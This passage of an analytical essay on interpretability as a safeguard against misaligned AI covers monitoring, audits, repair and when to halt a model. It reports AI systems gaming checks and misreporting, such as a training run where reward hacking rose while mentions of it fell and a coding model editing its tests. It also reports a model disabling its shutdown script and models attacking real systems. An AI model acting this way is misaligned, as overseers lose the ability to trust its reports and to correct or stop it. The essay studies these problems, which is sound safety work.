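where R is the reward for completing the task by breaking the rule, d is the chance of being caught, P is the penalty, and r is the expected reward for keeping the rule. Suppose R is 1, P is 2 and the task is so hard that r is only 0.2. An agent that cheats openly, with a 90 per cent chance of being caught, can expect −0.8. One that cheats without writing about it, with a 10 per cent chance, can expect 0.8. Training would therefore favour silent cheating over honest work unless the monitor caught at least 40 per cent of it.

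Google saw this happen by accident. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any production model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. According to results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), words related to hacking became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning over the run, while signs of reward hacking in the solutions rose by 26 per cent. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

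If those signs are a fair count of hacks, 100 hacks at the start would have become 126 by the end. The number the model mentioned would have fallen from about 89 to 80, and the number it didn't mention would have risen from about 11 to 46. The model was cheating more, but anyone who judged the run by the vocabulary of the reasoning would have thought it was cheating much less.

An all-clear can raise the odds that a model is good from 9:1 to 81:1 only if good models get it nine times as often as bad ones. If the developer trains every model until it passes, good and bad models all get the all-clear, and the odds stay at 9:1. The same worry applies to probes, NLAs and any other internal detector, because training can change a model's activations as well as its words.

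### Keeping the check separate

Developers can keep the reading out of training and use it only to check the result. Google's experience supports this. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the scoring, the model wrote about hacking roughly as often at the end as at the start. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the accident as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

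When a model fails such a check, its developer can look for the cause and remove it, without rewarding the model for passing. If the toxic persona feature became more active during training, for instance, the developer could search the data for bad advice and retrain from an earlier version. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common, which could help when the cause is the scoring rather than bad examples.

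The separation weakens if the developer keeps trying fixes until one silences the detector. Suppose none of the fixes removes the motive, but each has an independent 10 per cent chance of silencing the detector anyway. After ten attempts, there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one has done so. This puts much less pressure on the detector than gradient descent does, because the developer makes only ten choices, while gradient descent makes a vast number of small adjustments. But the developer would still need a second check, which had played no part in choosing the fix, to tell whether the motive was gone.

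## Whether transparency will come in time for early intervention

A developer who finds a bad motive in a fairly weak model can afford to get the fix wrong a few times. Optimists about interpretability expect most bad motives to come to light in this way. They accept that nobody can reliably read an AI's motives today, but think developers will be able to by the time it matters. At its strongest, their argument has four steps:

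1. Everything that happens inside a network is open to inspection.
2. The tools for making sense of it are improving, and AI systems can do more and more of the work.
3. Bad motives will appear in weaker models before they appear in dangerous ones.
4. Developers can trace those motives to their causes and correct them while there is still time.

In Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* (2025), Eric Ho points out that biologists have learned a lot from imperfect, indirect measurements, while AI researchers can record every activation and run as many experiments as they can pay for. He guessed that fewer than 150 people worldwide worked on interpretability full time, so the field's slow progress might be due to neglect as much as difficulty. Goodfire was already using AI agents for some of the research. Ho's colleague Cammarata, who argues that most neurons are understandable as they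 are, wants to run experiments "at agentic scale" and thinks the outlook may be far better than he had feared.

Easy access to a model's internals may help less than it seems. A commenter on Nanda's *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) who had experience in neuroscience doubted that better recordings and easier experiments would have solved that field's fundamental problems, and expected interpretability to run into the same ones.

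Amodei compares diagnosing and correcting a model to treating a patient. A doctor scans a patient, prescribes a drug and scans again to see whether it is working. A developer would examine a model for tendencies such as lying or seeking power, change its training, and examine it again. Amodei wants developers to keep these readings out of training and consult them sparingly, like a hidden test.

He also had evidence that the tools were improving quickly. By April 2025, Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet and could trace some of a model's reasoning, neither of which had been possible a year before. But he thought even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more.

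The claim that weaker models will show the problems first has some support. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind wrote that current models show hints of scheming, evaluation awareness and reward hacking that earlier ones didn't. If powerful AI comes soon, they expect the first truly dangerous systems to look fairly similar to today's language models, so practicing on current models should be useful.

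Repeated audits can make up for a poor tool. Suppose an audit has a 15 per cent chance of finding a hidden motive, about the best that Anthropic's auditor managed with an NLA and no training data. If ten successive models have the same motive and the audits succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one audit finds it is 1 − 0.85¹⁰, or about 80 per cent. But if the tool misses the motive for the same reason every time, the chance stays close to 15 per cent. And if a motive first appears in a model that can already do serious harm, audits of earlier models could not have found it. Anthropic's audits gave no warning of misalignment as severe as Mythos 5's, and Mythos 5 could already attack real companies.

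### From a Russian reply to a fault in the data

Anthropic followed one problem in Claude Opus 4.6 from symptom to cause. Early versions of the model, saved partway through training, sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Spanish, Arabic or another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues investigated in four stages:

1. They read NLA descriptions of the model's activations. In a transcript where it switched to Russian, the descriptions suggested that it was fixated on the idea that the user's first language was really Russian.
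2. They looked for mentions of languages in the descriptions of five transcripts, each with a switch to a different language. The model represented the language it was going to use well before it wrote anything in it.
3. They tested an obvious alternative. The Russian transcript's prompt mentioned vodka, which might have set off the switch, so they changed the word to "champagne". The model still answered in Russian. This fitted the NLA descriptions, which had mentioned Russian before the prompt reached the word "vodka".
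4. They inspected the training data and found faulty examples, in which the prompt was an English translation but the answer was still in the original language.

These examples explain the behaviour well. They teach a model to answer some English messages in Russian, and the model can predict which ones only by looking for hints about who wrote them. A developer who knows this can fix or remove the examples, retrain the model, and count the foreign-language replies to see whether the change worked.

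Finding a concealed motive would be much harder. A Russian answer to an English question is obvious, and the model wasn't hiding anything. The researchers could test the NLA's suggestion by changing a word. The cause was in Anthropic's own files, where a person could recognise it as a mistake. It was also fairly easy to guess, and older Claude models often guessed it in the test by Karvonen, Ong and colleagues.

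Model B, the coding model whose only aim is to pass its tests, would give an investigator much less evidence. Its code looks ordinary and passes the tests, so there is no symptom to start from. Its training rewarded solutions that passed, as its developers intended, so no single example looks faulty. The problem is that the training data lacked cases where passing the tests differed from doing what the user asked. Counting edited test files after a repair wouldn't show whether the repair had worked, because Model B might only have become more careful about when it edits them.

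Developers can sometimes trace a cause without looking inside the model. Nanda, Engels and colleagues describe an investigation of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. Its chain of thought suggested that it was confused about whether the problems or the shutdown took priority. When the researchers stated in the prompt that the shutdown took absolute precedence, the model always complied. Again, the symptom was visible, and this time the chain of thought also pointed to the cause.

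### One layer among several

Nanda once believed that interpretability was a realistic route to highly reliable safeguards, and possibly the only one. He now thinks that people who argue this way hold behavioural tests to a standard that interpretability doesn't meet either. A model can't easily fake its internal processing, but the tools that read this processing make errors, and nobody knows how to prove that a deceptive mechanism is absent. Without a major breakthrough, he expects neither method to be highly reliable against superintelligence. By "highly reliable" he tentatively means something like a 99.9 per cent chance of stopping a catastrophe.

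He recommends combining several imperfect methods. Developers could read a model's chain of thought, edit that reasoning so that the model believes it has ruled out being tested, question many copies separately and compare their answers, and set traps that tempt the model to misbehave. Interpretability would add another source of evidence, which may make different mistakes from the others.

If each layer of defence catches 80 per cent of dangerous plans and the layers fail independently, four layers miss 0.16 per cent and five miss about 0.03 per cent, so five layers are needed to catch 99.9 per cent. But if one dangerous plan in 100 gets past every layer for a shared reason, such as the model knowing about all of them, adding more layers cannot raise the share caught above 99 per cent.

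Nanda makes one large exception to his pessimism. He doesn't feel able to predict what would happen if AI systems did the equivalent of thousands of years of interpretability research, which he thinks could well happen before superintelligence. This leaves room for the optimists' hope that AI will do much of the work. However, someone would first have to make sure that the AI systems doing this research could be trusted to report honestly on other AI systems, which is part of the problem the research is supposed to solve.

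Another commenter on Nanda's essay argued that developers may need much less than high reliability. If each generation of AI helps build the next, the models will either fake their cooperation and pass on their own goals, or cooperate sincerely and make their successors better aligned. Developers would only have to tell whether deception was high and rising or low and falling. A mediocre tool could measure that trend if its error rates stayed the same across generations. But those rates might change, because models could get better at avoiding detection, which would also reduce the number of alarms. In Google's accidental experiment, talk of hacking became rarer while signs of actual hacking became more common.

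### Amodei's forecast after twenty months

Amodei has set Anthropic an unusually definite goal of interpretability that can reliably detect most model problems by 2027. As of December 2026, that leaves a few weeks if he meant the start of 2027, or a year if he meant the end. The tools aren't close to detecting hidden motives reliably. Even with an NLA, Anthropic's auditor usually missed the planted motive when it didn't have the training data. But the goal covers all kinds of problems, and the tools have done better on ordinary faults such as the language switching. Amodei has also bet that even very advanced AI can be reliably diagnosed within five to ten years, which can't be settled until some time between 2030 and 2035.

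He saw a race between interpretability and model intelligence, and worried that systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. Whether or not today's models fit that description, some can already do real damage unaided, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed. Interpretability tools have improved since April 2025, when NLAs didn't exist, but developers already need more from them than they can provide.

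Amodei also considered interpretability the most likely source of "smoking gun" evidence that autonomous AI is dangerous. In 2025 he thought no truly compelling evidence existed, partly because nobody could catch a model thinking deceitful thoughts. The strongest evidence since then has come from what models did and wrote, as in the investigations of Mythos 5.

### Two laboratories change course

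The interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic used to aim for a complete understanding of neural networks, but both have since moved to work that affects safety sooner. In September 2025, Nanda, who worked on DeepMind's team, told Robert Wiblin of the podcast *80,000 Hours* that the most ambitious vision for the field was probably dead. The DeepMind team explained its change of direction that December in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

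The team thought the strongest argument for the new approach was that it seemed to make a real difference. More capable models also made it possible to study new questions, and the team was disappointed with its own and others' progress on reverse-engineering. Errors in SAE reconstructions persisted. When researchers disabled one part of a network, other parts sometimes compensated, which made the experiments hard to interpret. Agents that work over many steps and use outside tools made the computation even more complicated. The team had also spent much of 2024 improving SAEs by measures such as reconstruction error, and later felt that this had taught it little about whether SAEs were useful.

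The team now recommends starting from a practical task that gives clear feedback, such as finding a planted goal, and trying the simplest methods first. Its favourite example is the audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's measured rate of misalignment had fallen to zero, but rose to about 8 per cent when Anthropic's researchers steered the model away from evaluation awareness. The best steering vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts. SAEs did no better, despite years of work on them, and the researchers didn't need to understand most of what was happening inside the model.

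On 3 December 2026, Lindsey wrote that the priorities of Anthropic's team had shifted in a similar way over the past year, towards research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that the company needs to explain incidents in which its models attacked real people and systems, and these investigations often depend on knowing what a model was thinking. Another is that models are doing more of their thinking without writing it down, which makes it more urgent to monitor activations directly. The team still does basic research on how models think and generalise. In August 2026, some researchers at Anthropic were also still pursuing the older ambition of reading a network as people read a computer program, but the network they were studying had a single layer.

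Some people see these changes as a retreat. In the discussion of DeepMind's post, one commenter complained that much of AI safety research had stopped trying to solve the whole problem, and that "everyone sure seems to have given up". The commenter later clarified that the complaint was mostly about other parts of the field. Hendrycks, a long-standing critic of reverse-engineering, called the outcome entirely foreseeable. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that judging interpretability by scores on practical tasks will push out the search for understanding, because interpretability will have to compete with methods that need fewer resources and never aimed at understanding.

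Others think the field is maturing. Another commenter cited Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science, who thought that paradigms gain their status by solving problems that practitioners recognise as acute. DeepMind's team accepts that the biggest discoveries may come from open-ended, curiosity-driven research, though its members disagree about how much of it to do. They want some researchers to continue with it but think too many already work on it.

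The changes count against one version of the optimists' argument, in which a near-complete scan reveals whatever is wrong with a model. Early intervention may not require such a complete scan. A steering vector that exposes one kind of misbehaviour, or a probe that detects one kind of cheating, is useful if developers know what to look for. The lack of a fuller understanding matters most for finding problems nobody has thought of and for showing that a bad motive is absent.

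### When an alarm sounds

Yudkowsky and Soares ask what developers will do when an alarm sounds. Suppose a tool indicates that a new model is looking for a way to escape its developer's control. The developer then knows there is a problem, but not how to build a model without it. The developer could keep training until the alarm stops, but this might only teach the model to avoid triggering the alarm. It could go back to an earlier version, but if it repeats the same training without finding the cause, the motive will probably return.

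A repair can also look more thorough than it is. Shone and Dunlap examined open models that had gone through "unlearning", training meant to make a model forget dangerous knowledge, in this case about cyberattacks. Most of the methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge without removing it. They used the models' neurons to find out how the methods did this, so reading internals can help check a repair as well as find a fault.

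If no repair works, the company has to hold the model back, and the people who lose money will want good evidence. An AI control researcher, who studies how to use models safely even if they are scheming, doubted in a comment on Nanda's essay that evidence from a model's internals would convince others it was deceptive. Anthropic's investigation supports this doubt, because its researchers called the evidence from Mythos 5's activations only weakly suggestive even though they already knew about the attacks. Internal readings could give the earliest warning, before a model has done anything wrong, but there would then be no bad behaviour to back them up.

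A company can avoid some of this argument by deciding in advance how strong a warning has to be. In a simple model, it should stop when

p × H > C

where p is the probability that the bad motive is real, H is the expected harm if it is real and the company carries on, and C is the cost of stopping. If H is 1,000 times C, stopping is worthwhile at any probability above 0.1 per cent, so even an alarm that is right only one time in 100 is reason enough. But a company that counts only the hundredth of the harm that would fall on itself would carry on unless the probability was above 10 per cent. The right threshold therefore depends on whose losses count, which no reading tool can determine.

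Tracing a cause, retraining and checking the result also take time. In 2025, Amodei hoped that restricting China's access to advanced chips would give democratic countries a lead of a year or two, part of which they could spend on interpretability, but he was sceptical that competing companies would slow down. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that his own company paused the general release of new advanced models at the end of November 2026 so that safety and security measures could keep up. The pause gives Anthropic more time before the public gets its next model, but it doesn't in itself stop the company from training stronger models or using them internally, and it doesn't bind competitors.

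Someone also has to keep the monitor running and have the authority to act on its warnings. As Henry stresses, the monitor that OpenAI thinks would have caught the Hugging Face breach in time wasn't running. In his 2025 essay, Amodei suggested that governments require AI companies to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. He thought the tools were too immature for a law to require the tests themselves. A disclosure rule would let outsiders see whether a company had a plan for responding to a warning, but the company would still decide whether to stop.
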